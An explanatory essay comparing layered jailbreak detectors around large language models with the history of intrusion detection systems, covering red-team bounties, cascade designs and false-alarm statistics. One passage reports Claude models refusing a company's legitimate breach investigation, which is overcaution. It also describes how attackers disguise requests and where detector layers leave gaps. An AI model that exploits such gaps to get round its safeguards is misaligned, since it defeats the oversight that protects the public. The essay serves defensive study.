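# Do layered jailbreak detectors fail the way intrusion detection systems did?

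## How misuse detectors and intrusion detection systems work

A large language model answers questions and carries out tasks that users describe in ordinary language. The most capable models can provide enough information about biology, chemistry and computer security to help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The companies that run them therefore add detectors, which are smaller automatic systems that check what users send and what the model writes back, and intervene when an exchange looks like misuse. Companies also call these detectors classifiers, monitors or guardrails. Their nearest precedent is the intrusion detection system, which computer security has used for decades to monitor computers and networks for signs of attack.

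### Jailbreaks

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should withhold. Those safeguards may be the model's own training, the detectors around it, or both. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for one of its strongest models, includes one set of jailbreak tests on the model with the production detectors switched off and another on the model and its detectors together. Results from the first set don't show what an outsider could get from the real service, which also runs the detectors.

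Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which sorts jailbreaks into three grades. A minor jailbreak unlocks only material that the detectors block out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviors.

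The last grade gets most of the attention because of what a non-expert would need to make a weapon. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that a non-expert needs detailed answers to a long series of questions, and needs them to be reliable because he or she cannot check the science. A trick that works on one question in ten is not much use for this. The paper defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably works on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draws out specific, detailed answers.

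The standard for calling a jailbreak universal varies in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions. In its results, however, it uses the term only for an attack that answers all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. An attack that answers six or seven is classed as a "high-risk vulnerability" instead. A statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak can therefore be true even if an attack succeeded on most of the questions.

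### One request, step by step

When a user sends Claude Fable 5 a question about a virus, the first check happens before the model writes anything. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers run on every user request and on everything else the model reads, including stored memory, files, web search results, and content from connected services. Even an attached document can therefore trigger a block.

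If the input check lets the request through, the model may still decline it because of its training. This training is a layer of defense even though no separate program is involved, and it operates on the same text as the input check.

If the model does answer, an output detector checks the answer as the model writes it. The model generates tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends them to the user as it goes. After each token, the detector that Sharma and colleagues built estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer. It cannot take back the words that the user has already seen, so a late detection is a partial failure.

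The older response to a blocked request is a refusal, but Fable 5 normally uses a fallback, in which a less capable model takes over the request. Anthropic sends blocked biology and chemistry questions to Opus 5 and blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, and tells the user that the model has changed. The Opus models have their own safeguards and may block the request again. Users can turn the switching off, in which case the conversation pauses instead. Programmers who use the model through its API have to set up the fallback themselves.

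A last layer works after the model has answered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three parts of the company's defenses against misuse: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption". The third part includes batch-level monitoring, which looks for misuse across many requests or accounts rather than in each request alone. This layer can lead to an account's suspension, but it can't stop an answer that has already been sent.

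An input classifier reads only the request, and an output classifier reads only the answer. Either can miss harm that becomes visible when the two are read together, so Cunningham and colleagues moved to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer along with the request. All three detectors are usually language models themselves, smaller than the one they guard.

An activation probe reads the guarded model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing text, instead of the text itself. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The guarded model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Using Google's open Gemma models as an example, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about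 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even a 4-billion-parameter model as a separate detector needs about 8 billion.

### Four rates

Each of these kinds of detector scores an exchange and flags it if the score is above a threshold the company picks. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also stops more innocent people. Four rates describe the outcome. The invented counts below are for a service that receives 10,000 requests, 100 of which are misuse.

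| | Real misuse | Harmless | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

- The **detection rate** is the share of real misuse that the detector flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. Statisticians call it the true-positive rate.
- The **false-alarm rate**, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless requests that it flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%.
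- The **base rate** is the share of all requests that are really misuse: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged requests that are really misuse: 90 of 189, or about 48%.

The first two rates describe the detector at a given threshold, and the third describes the traffic. Precision depends on all three. The detector in the table has good rates, yet slightly more than half of the users it flags are innocent, and a lower base rate would increase that share. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson based a well-known calculation about intrusion detection on this effect of the base rate.

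A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of 19 systems for supervising language models, the commercial product Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of jailbreaks, but it also flagged 81.9% of a set of harmless requests that the testers had phrased like jailbreaks. It was responding largely to how a request was phrased and much less to what it asked for. Ordinary users seldom write that way, so 81.9% is not an estimate of how often the product would flag their harmless requests. A false-alarm rate can vary enormously depending on which harmless requests are used to measure it.

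Companies sometimes choose a high false-alarm rate on purpose. Anthropic says it sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger even on requests that are probably innocent, so that a dangerous request is less likely to get through. It calls this a "safety margin." According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and narrowed the block two months later, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing.

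A fifth figure, the flag rate, is the share of all traffic that a detector flags, rightly or wrongly. In the table it is 1.89%. Companies often report it because they can measure it on live traffic without knowing who meant harm. Cunningham and colleagues give 0.05% for their final system over a month of real use. Anthropic presents that number as the refusal rate on harmless queries in its plain-language summary of the same work, which is close to right only if nearly all the flagged requests were harmless. The detection rate is even harder to measure on live traffic, because the misuse a detector misses is never flagged and so can't be counted. Published detection rates come from test sets, and their reliability depends on how good the attacks in those sets are.

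### Two ways of layering

There are two quite different ways to combine detectors, and people call both of them "layered".

In block-on-any layering, the system stops a request if any detector flags it. In the system of Sharma and colleagues, for example, an input classifier and an output classifier can each end the exchange. An attacker therefore needs joint evasion, which means getting one request past every detector and still receiving a useful answer. Adding a detector can raise but never lower the number of attacks caught. The same is true of false alarms, because an innocent request also has to pass every detector.

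In an escalation cascade, a first detector that uses little compute selects which requests go to a second detector that uses more. The misuse monitor described in OpenAI's system card works this way. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model that can reason about the content determines where the message falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Cunningham and colleagues use an activation probe as the first stage, which passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Cascades mainly save compute, but they also improve accuracy. A flag at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the company can set that stage to flag requests more readily without annoying users.

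In a plain cascade, an attack that the first detector misses never reaches the second, so even a very good second detector cannot make up for the miss. The cascade catches only the attacks that all of its stages would flag, while block-on-any layering catches every attack that at least one detector would flag. Adding a second stage to a cascade therefore reduces false alarms and expense, but it reduces misses only indirectly, by allowing the first stage to use a lower threshold.

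How much this hurts depends on the first stage's task. Deciding whether a message is about biology is much easier than deciding whether it is a disguised request for help with a weapon, and a topic filter can be very broad. OpenAI's first stage does the easier task. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their own first stage targets jailbreak attempts directly. In an earlier version, they set its threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test collections, and that version sent about 10% of traffic onward.

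Real systems mix the two designs. OpenAI's first stage contains several classifiers, and any one of them can trigger escalation, so it is block-on-any layering inside a cascade, with escalation in place of blocking. The model's trained refusals are separate from the cascade and can stop a request that every detector passed. OpenAI calls its monitor a "layered, real-time automated oversight system", which is accurate but doesn't specify which misses the later layers can correct. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, the deciding score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the larger second-stage classifier's score (45%), so the second stage adjusts the probe's result instead of replacing it.

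### Intrusion detection

NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency, describes intrusion detection as monitoring events in a computer system or network and analyzing them for signs of security violations. An intrusion detection system is software that automates this process and reports what it finds. An intrusion prevention system can also try to stop the attack. By that definition, most detectors around a language model are prevention systems, because they cut off an answer without waiting for a person to review an alert.

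A network-based intrusion detection system watches network traffic, usually where an organization's network connects to outside networks. A host-based system runs on a single computer and watches its logs, running programs and changes to its files. NIST adds two further types, one for wireless protocols and one for unusual flows of traffic, such as the floods that knock a website offline. It recommends combining types, and says that most organizations need at least network-based and host-based systems, because each type detects some events that the others cannot. The same reasoning lies behind pairing a text classifier, which inspects a model's inputs and outputs, with an activation probe, which inspects its internal activity.

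Intrusion detection systems recognize attacks in two main ways. Signature detection compares events with patterns from known attacks. It is fast and its alerts are easy to interpret, but it cannot detect an attack for which no one has written a signature. (Security researchers also call this "misuse detection", a narrower sense of "misuse" than the one used for language models.) Anomaly detection builds a profile of normal activity and flags departures from it, so it may catch new attacks. However, unusual behavior is often innocent, as in NIST's example of a harmless incident, in which a user mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong machine.

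Detectors for language models only partly fit this division. *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak guardrails, describes rule-based detectors that look for fixed patterns of text. Like signatures, they need little computation and are easy to interpret, but they do poorly when a jailbreak departs from the known patterns. According to the review, learned classifiers generalize better to new jailbreaks. They don't fit the anomaly category, however, because an anomaly detector learns mainly what is normal, while Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on examples of both forbidden and permitted content.

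Misuse detection and intrusion detection invite comparison because, in both, attacks are rare, harmless traffic is so heavy that even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, and attackers adapt. An adaptive attacker knows the defense, or can test it, and changes the attack accordingly. NIST warned in 2007 that attackers often target the detection systems themselves, to stop them from detecting attacks or to read the list of weaknesses stored inside. Cunningham and colleagues start from the premise that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defenses that used to work.

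*A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) describes each computer in a network as having a true state at any time, 0 if it is secure and 1 if an attacker controls it. The defender can't see this state and has only an observation of it, which may be a false positive, a false negative or inconclusive. A company that runs a language model is in the same position, with conversations in place of computers.

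### Defense in depth

Both fields use defense in depth to make up for the weakness of single detectors. Anthropic explains the term as a variety of safety mechanisms that are each imperfect but together make a model very difficult to misuse.

Layered defenses are usually pictured as slices of Swiss cheese, a model the psychologist James Reason proposed to explain accidents in complex organizations such as hospitals. Each slice is a barrier with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* explains that Reason distinguished two kinds of hole: active failures, which are errors by people on the front line, and latent failures, such as a design flaw that goes unnoticed until something exposes it. Sharma and colleagues, who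 apply the model to their classifiers, had a latent failure in their own system. Their output classifier correctly flagged harmful answers, but a mistake in the surrounding software let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

In Reason's account of the Swiss cheese model, the holes open and close at random, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the model draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". An adaptive attacker, unlike a hospital error, searches for holes and will use any path through all the layers for as long as it stays open. The model still suits block-on-any layering fairly well, provided the layers do not all miss the same attacks. It suits a cascade badly, because an attack that the first layer misses never reaches the second. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the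 two, so that a request that gets past one has no special advantage against the other.

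## The case that layers give real protection

Anthropic offers one model under two names. Vetted organizations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, while anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the two differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive for Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to all users, so the public release depends on the layers around the model.

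The developers who rely on these layers argue that they protect in combination, and don't claim that any single detector is reliable. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defense is perfectly robust, and Anthropic says the same about every AI system on the market. A text classifier, an activation probe and the model's own trained refusals work from different evidence, so a disguise that gets past one will often leave signs that another can detect. Someone who wants to build a weapon has to get past all of them on one question after another and still get answers good enough to use, which on this view few people have the skill and time to do.

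Disguising a question to get past detectors can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. When they disguised the same questions using two attacks of a kind that could evade Anthropic's earlier detectors, the score fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would give 25%. A non-expert who can't check the science would get little from such unreliable answers. But some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, and the team expects that attackers can find new ones that reduce it even less.

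### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first full system of this kind dates from early 2025. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the detectors should allow and block. The list for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of household chemicals and restricts help with purifying controlled ones. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for each category on the list. The team translated and reworded these examples, applied known jailbreak techniques to them, and used the results to train an input classifier and an output classifier. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new training data without waiting for real attacks.

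The team then paid outsiders to attack a prototype. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programs for finding security flaws, and counted about 183 of them as active. The attackers knew the system's architecture and could query it repeatedly. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. For most of the program, they could also learn which answers were detailed enough to count, and then try once more. A real attacker without scientific training would not get that feedback.

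The attackers sent in 113 reports after an estimated 4,720 hours of work (the true figure could be about 3,200 to 7,400). No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, though nine answered more than six to that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five. Many of the best reports also exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that collected points through volume, so these counts probably overstate what the attackers learned.

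However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it much too strict for a commercial product. A detector that refuses that much traffic should be hard to get past.

The most direct evidence for layering comes from a test in which the team ran a random tenth of the attackers' prompts against the system with different layers switched on. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards. (The figure is low, probably because attackers had changed the questions so much in trying to get them through.) Safety training reduced the success rate to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that the model's training let through, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest. This is the pattern we would expect if the developers'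 argument is right. But these are averages over all attempts, including the many poor ones, and an attacker who finds one prompt design that works can keep using it.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker. They assumed that making a weapon takes N steps, and that at each step the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets only partial information. The 60% comes from their most successful attacker. If only detailed answers counted, the chance of completing every step would be 0.6 to the power N, which is about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. The team acknowledges that treating the steps as independent is a simplification. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, because whatever gets one question past the detectors will probably get the next one past them too. These low probabilities therefore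 apply only as long as nobody has a universal jailbreak.

To show that classifiers could be practical, the team trained another pair from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to block only chemical weapons content. This pair cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. The 2025 paper's evidence that people could not break the classifiers therefore comes from a different system than its evidence that they were practical to use. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

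### The January 2026 system

Cunningham and colleagues wanted a system that would cost less, refuse fewer harmless requests and resist the attacks that had beaten the old one. They put an activation probe in front of the exchange classifier that had replaced the separate input and output classifiers.

The probe scores every exchange, token by token, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. A single odd word can produce a high score, so the team trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens and uses a running average in live operation. Training also gives the most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange often opens with harmless sentences, and without the weighting, training would push the probe to give those sentences high scores too.

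If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the answer goes ahead. If it rises above the threshold, which happens on about 5.5% of traffic, the system also runs an exchange classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and refuses if the result is too high. Both scores are log-odds, so zero means that harm is as likely as not, and a positive number means that harm is more likely. Suppose the probe gives an exchange +3. If the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.2, which still points toward harm. If the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.15, and the classifier has overruled the probe.

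The classifier checks only 5.5% of traffic and can clear an exchange as well as condemn it, so this design is quite different from a row of barriers that can each stop a request. An attacker can succeed by keeping the probe's score low throughout, or by getting a classifier score low enough to pull down the average. But Anthropic says that a model's internal state is much harder to manipulate than its output, and that the probe "appears to see things the external classifier can't, and vice versa." In tests on saved attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

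Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. A defense that adds so little compute can run on every conversation, and the compute saved can go toward a better second stage.

### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in roughly the same way. They paid red-teamers, people who attack a system at its owner's request, to query the guarded model through its API and find one approach that would get it to answer eight questions about weapons. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is any attack that got answers to at least six of the eight, which includes universal jailbreaks. The "last generation" system is the team's own rebuild of the 2025 design.

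| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Compute, relative to last generation | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (input and output classifiers) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 150% | 0.038% |
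| Two-stage cascade, no probe | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The production system had the lowest rate of the four, but one vulnerability is too few to show that it is the most robust, as the team concludes. If it were exactly as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, red-teamers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average over 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none almost half the time. Even if it were as weak as the last generation, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The counts of 1, 2 and 5 are compatible with almost any order among the three newer systems.

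The difference between the old and new systems is better supported. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three newer systems combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the last-generation system. If all four were equally easy to break, the last-generation system would have 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are harder to break, if the tests were comparable.

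They were not entirely comparable. The guarded model changed twice, as the table shows. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters for the first two systems, because the earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The terms of the bounty also changed before the tests of the two-stage cascade and the production system. The top reward rose to $35,000, the team replaced four of the eight questions, and red-teamers received sample questions with their grading criteria, which should have made the system easier to break. Partial attacks earned less than before, which may have discouraged people from reporting them. Queries also stopped using up credits, so people may have sent more that had no real chance of working. That would lower the number of vulnerabilities per query even if the system were no stronger. It is hard to say which way these changes bias the comparison.

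Results for universal jailbreaks look better, but a result of zero does not show that none exist. Red-teamers found four against the last generation, after an average of 27 hours of work by their own account, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the two-stage cascade or the production system. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result of zero therefore depended on who took part and how much effort they were willing to make. The production system's zero comes from the same kind of bounty, with about a third as many queries.

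The hours are still useful for estimating the effort an attack takes. The one high-risk attack on the production system took its finder 30 hours, but all the red-teamers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours, and the others found nothing that serious. The total is the better estimate because nobody knows in advance who will succeed. It puts the attack out of reach for most people working alone, but not for a well-funded group or anyone who gets the method from someone else.

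### Two refusal rates for the old design

Cunningham and colleagues give the refusal rate of the earlier approach as 0.38% in their introduction and 0.073% in their comparison of the four systems. They don't explain the difference, but the figures come from different measurements of different systems.

The 0.38% comes from Sharma and colleagues, who ran their chemical weapons classifiers on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. It is the increase over Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals without the classifiers. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so the true figure could easily be as low as about 0.2% or as high as about 0.6%. The 0.073% comes from the later rebuild, which also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons and guarded a different model. The team set the rebuilt system's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured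 refusals during the system's first week on live traffic.

Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct when measured from 0.38%. Measured from 0.073%, the drop is about 32%. The production system also refuses slightly more than either of the two intermediate designs. Its clear advantage is that it uses about one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Refusals were rare in all four systems, which supports the developers' case more than the 87% drop does, because it shows that the extra layers needn't stop many ordinary users when the detectors cover only a narrow subject.

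### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI decided in 2025 to treat ChatGPT agent, and then its GPT-5 thinking model, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own framework for dangerous capabilities. Both models had an escalation cascade like the one on GPT-6 Astra, but Cunningham and colleagues note that GPT-5's topic filter checked only whether the content was related to biology.

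Attackers have to hide more from a topic filter than from a filter that looks for jailbreaks. Anthropic's probe lets an attacker talk openly about biology, as long as nothing in the exchange looks harmful. To get past OpenAI's topic filter, an attacker has to hide that the conversation is about biology at all, while still getting the guarded model to understand the question and answer it well. Hiding the subject completely should reduce the quality of the answer more than hiding the intent would. If the disguise is incomplete, a model that can reason about the content examines the exchange.

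The drawback is that every legitimate biology question goes to the second tier, which uses more compute. This is manageable while biology is a small part of what people ask about, but becomes less so as the list of sensitive subjects grows. Cybersecurity in particular overlaps with a great deal of ordinary programming.

### Published jailbreaks against published filters

The evidence so far comes from companies testing their own products. For an academic test, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The researchers ran well-known jailbreak methods on seven models, including Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o, then checked the prompts and answers with a range of filters. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. Earlier studies had usually tested the model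 alone, and the researchers suggest that this led them to overestimate how well jailbreaks work in practice.

Their results for the open model Mistral-7B illustrate why developers want different kinds of detector. GradSafe, which examines how the model's parameters would respond to a prompt, missed every attempt by a method called CodeChameleon but only 8% of those by another method, AdvPrompter. InjecGuard, a text classifier, missed none of the CodeChameleon attempts and 55% of the AdvPrompter ones. Layering the two filters so that a flag from either blocks the prompt would have caught all of the CodeChameleon attempts and at least 92% of the AdvPrompter ones.

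OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model from 2025, did nearly as well on its own. It missed no more than 5% of the attempts by any of nine methods on Mistral-7B. Running a reasoning model on every message is expensive, and a cascade like OpenAI's provides much of the benefit at lower cost. High detection rates also usually bring more false alarms, and Xin and colleagues conclude that the filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and allowing harmless requests.

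As they point out, most published jailbreaks aim only at the model's trained refusals and don't account for a filter. The benchmark therefore measures protection against people who reuse known methods, not against an adaptive attacker who has studied the filters. That protection still matters a lot, because the developers worry most about non-experts, who are also the people most likely to copy a published method. Some of the more advanced attacks got past the filters, but they were less effective overall, which fits what happened to Opus 4's science scores under disguise.

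### Layers on Anthropic's newer models

Anthropic's more recent releases rely more on detectors than Sonnet 4.5 did. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. For cybersecurity, where the new model was stronger, the company chose a wider safety margin while it works to make the classifiers more robust and reduce false alarms.

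That choice suggests that the company doesn't fully trust its own layers, since the margin would be unnecessary if the classifiers could reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it hasn't found evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out less severe ones. It also says that the updated cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

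The company also uses a newer layer that runs after Claude answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction, added after each response, that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the exchange. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the assessment needs only a few extra tokens.

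On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't include misuse that both missed. A 1% false-alarm rate would be far too high for refusing requests, since it is twenty times the share of traffic that the January 2026 system refuses. It is more tolerable when the result is a ranked list for human reviewers.

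The most useful finding came from live traffic, where Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has, since June 2026, revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This strongly supports adding a detector that works differently from the rest. It also means that large-scale misuse had been getting past the layers Anthropic already had.

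## The case that layered detectors repeat the failure of intrusion detection

Pessimists expect detectors for language models to fail as much of intrusion detection did. A detector does well when its developers test it on attacks they know about, then does badly once attackers study it and change their methods. On this view, adding a second or third detector makes little difference, because developers build and test it the same way. An attacker who can search for a request that gets past one detector can also search for one that gets past three. Evading all three is harder, but someone with enough patience or computing power can still do it.

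### What failed in intrusion detection

How much the history of intrusion detection supports this argument depends on what went wrong there, which people have debated for more than twenty years. Bekker (2003) reported that the research firm Gartner had called intrusion detection systems a "market failure" and expected them to be obsolete by 2005. Gartner analyst Richard Stiennon, quoted in IT Business, questioned the value of "telling you after the fact that you've had a hacker" and wanted companies to buy products that stopped intrusions.

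Vendors attacked the report, which SC Magazine says soon became known as "IDS is Dead." According to eWeek's *Snort Author Stands by IDS* (2003), one critic was Marty Roesch, who wrote the popular open-source system Snort. By September of that year Gartner's advice was milder. It told companies to keep detecting intrusions but to stop buying stand-alone network systems for it, because firewalls would soon do the job (reproduced in TaoSecurity, 2003). Gartner was still publishing a buyer's guide to these systems sixteen years later. In that guide, *Market Guide for Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, Lawson and Watts (2019) rated them the best at detection in network security, but noted that firewalls were absorbing them at the network's edge.

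Intrusion detection products merged with others, and organizations went on detecting intrusions. The clearer failure was in research. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) pointed to a striking gap between the many papers on anomaly detection with machine learning and the very few networks that used it. Most operators relied on signatures. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) concluded that detection without signatures still produced too many false alarms to be viable.

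Alongside signatures, organizations adopted endpoint detection, which records what programs do on each computer. These tools can block clear-cut attacks, but organizations often use them to alert analysts to suspicious behavior, which the analysts then investigate. This precedent is therefore a much stronger reason to distrust learned detectors that do well in papers than to conclude that detection is useless.

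### Sommer and Paxson's five reasons

Sommer and Paxson gave five reasons for the gap, and some carry over to language models much better than others.

They first pointed out that an online shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, while a false alarm in intrusion detection takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be a disaster. Attacks are also so rare that false alarms can easily outnumber real ones, as Axelsson had shown. Erbacher calculated that if a network receives 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of the packets carrying that data, the detector would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about twelve an hour, so the organization would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. A system that judged whole connections instead of single packets would raise far fewer alarms, but even a hundredth as many analysts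 would be too many for most organizations.

A company that runs a language model doesn't need an analyst to review each flag, because it can refuse the request or use a fallback automatically. A false alarm then usually causes the user only a minor inconvenience, so false alarms are much more tolerable than in intrusion detection, at least for detectors that block. In batch-level monitoring, however, people review the flagged accounts, so false alarms again take up reviewers' time. Missing a request for help with a weapon could also do more harm than missing most network intrusions.

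Training data was also scarce. Organizations rarely share traffic that contains private information, and nobody has examples of attacks that don't exist yet. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is good at recognizing things that resemble its training examples and much worse at spotting something new, which is what an anomaly detector has to do. Developers of jailbreak detectors have an easier task because they can have a language model write as many examples as they need, as Sharma and colleagues did. But those examples reflect known techniques and the kinds of misuse that one model generates, so the classifier still has to recognize something new when a jailbreak resembles none of them.

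Sommer and Paxson's third reason was what they called the semantic gap. An anomaly detector can show that a connection is unusual, but the operator wants to know whether it is an attack. A jailbreak classifier closes much of this gap, because its developers train it on descriptions of harmful content and its score estimates harm. But it still can't determine why someone is asking. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, spent four days in July 2026 reconstructing a breach of its own systems. Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work, because taking an exploit apart to understand it looks much like preparing to use one. The team switched to a model it could run on its own hardware.

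Network traffic also varies enormously, even from hour to hour on a single network, so a profile of normal activity is hard to build. Chatbot requests vary at least as much, but a classifier trained on both harmful and harmless examples doesn't need a complete profile of normal requests. The low refusal rates of Anthropic's weapons classifiers suggest that this variety is manageable when the forbidden subject is narrow, though it is harder to handle in a broad field such as cybersecurity.

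The last reason, that detectors are hard to evaluate well, applies almost unchanged to jailbreak detectors. Intrusion detection researchers had little realistic public data, and their opponents would react to whatever they built. For years, many researchers relied on one collection of artificial traffic.

### The Lincoln Laboratory evaluations

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran large comparisons of intrusion detection systems in 1998 and 1999, funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Real traffic contains private email and passwords, so the laboratory simulated an Air Force base and generated both the harmless traffic and the attacks. For the 1999 round, it gave participants three weeks of training data, two of them free of attacks so that anomaly detectors could learn what was normal. Eight sites took part, according to Lippmann, Haines and colleagues in *Analysis and Results of the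 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*. The laboratory launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types, and the systems raised fewer than 10 false alarms a day.

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a detailed critique published in 2000, McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had checked whether its simulated traffic would set off as many false alarms as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of malformed data that can look like an attack, and the simulation seemed to leave most of it out.

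The simulated traffic was also very light. The four days that McHugh sampled averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, for a base that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. One university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500 kilobits per second. The laboratory reported false alarms per day, so the same detector would raise ten times as many with ten times as much traffic of the same kind. The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. Each of the four categories had a similar number of attacks, between 34 and 114, although probes were by far the most common on real networks.

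McHugh could show only that these flaws might have distorted the results. Mahoney and Chan (2003) went further in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* by building a detector that they said "could not possibly work." It checked one byte in the first packet of each incoming connection and raised an alarm if that byte had a value that did not appear in the training data.

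The best version used the third of the four numbers in the sender's internet address and caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official evaluation had caught 40% to 55%. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in an equal duration of real traffic from a university server, the same version caught none of the attacks.

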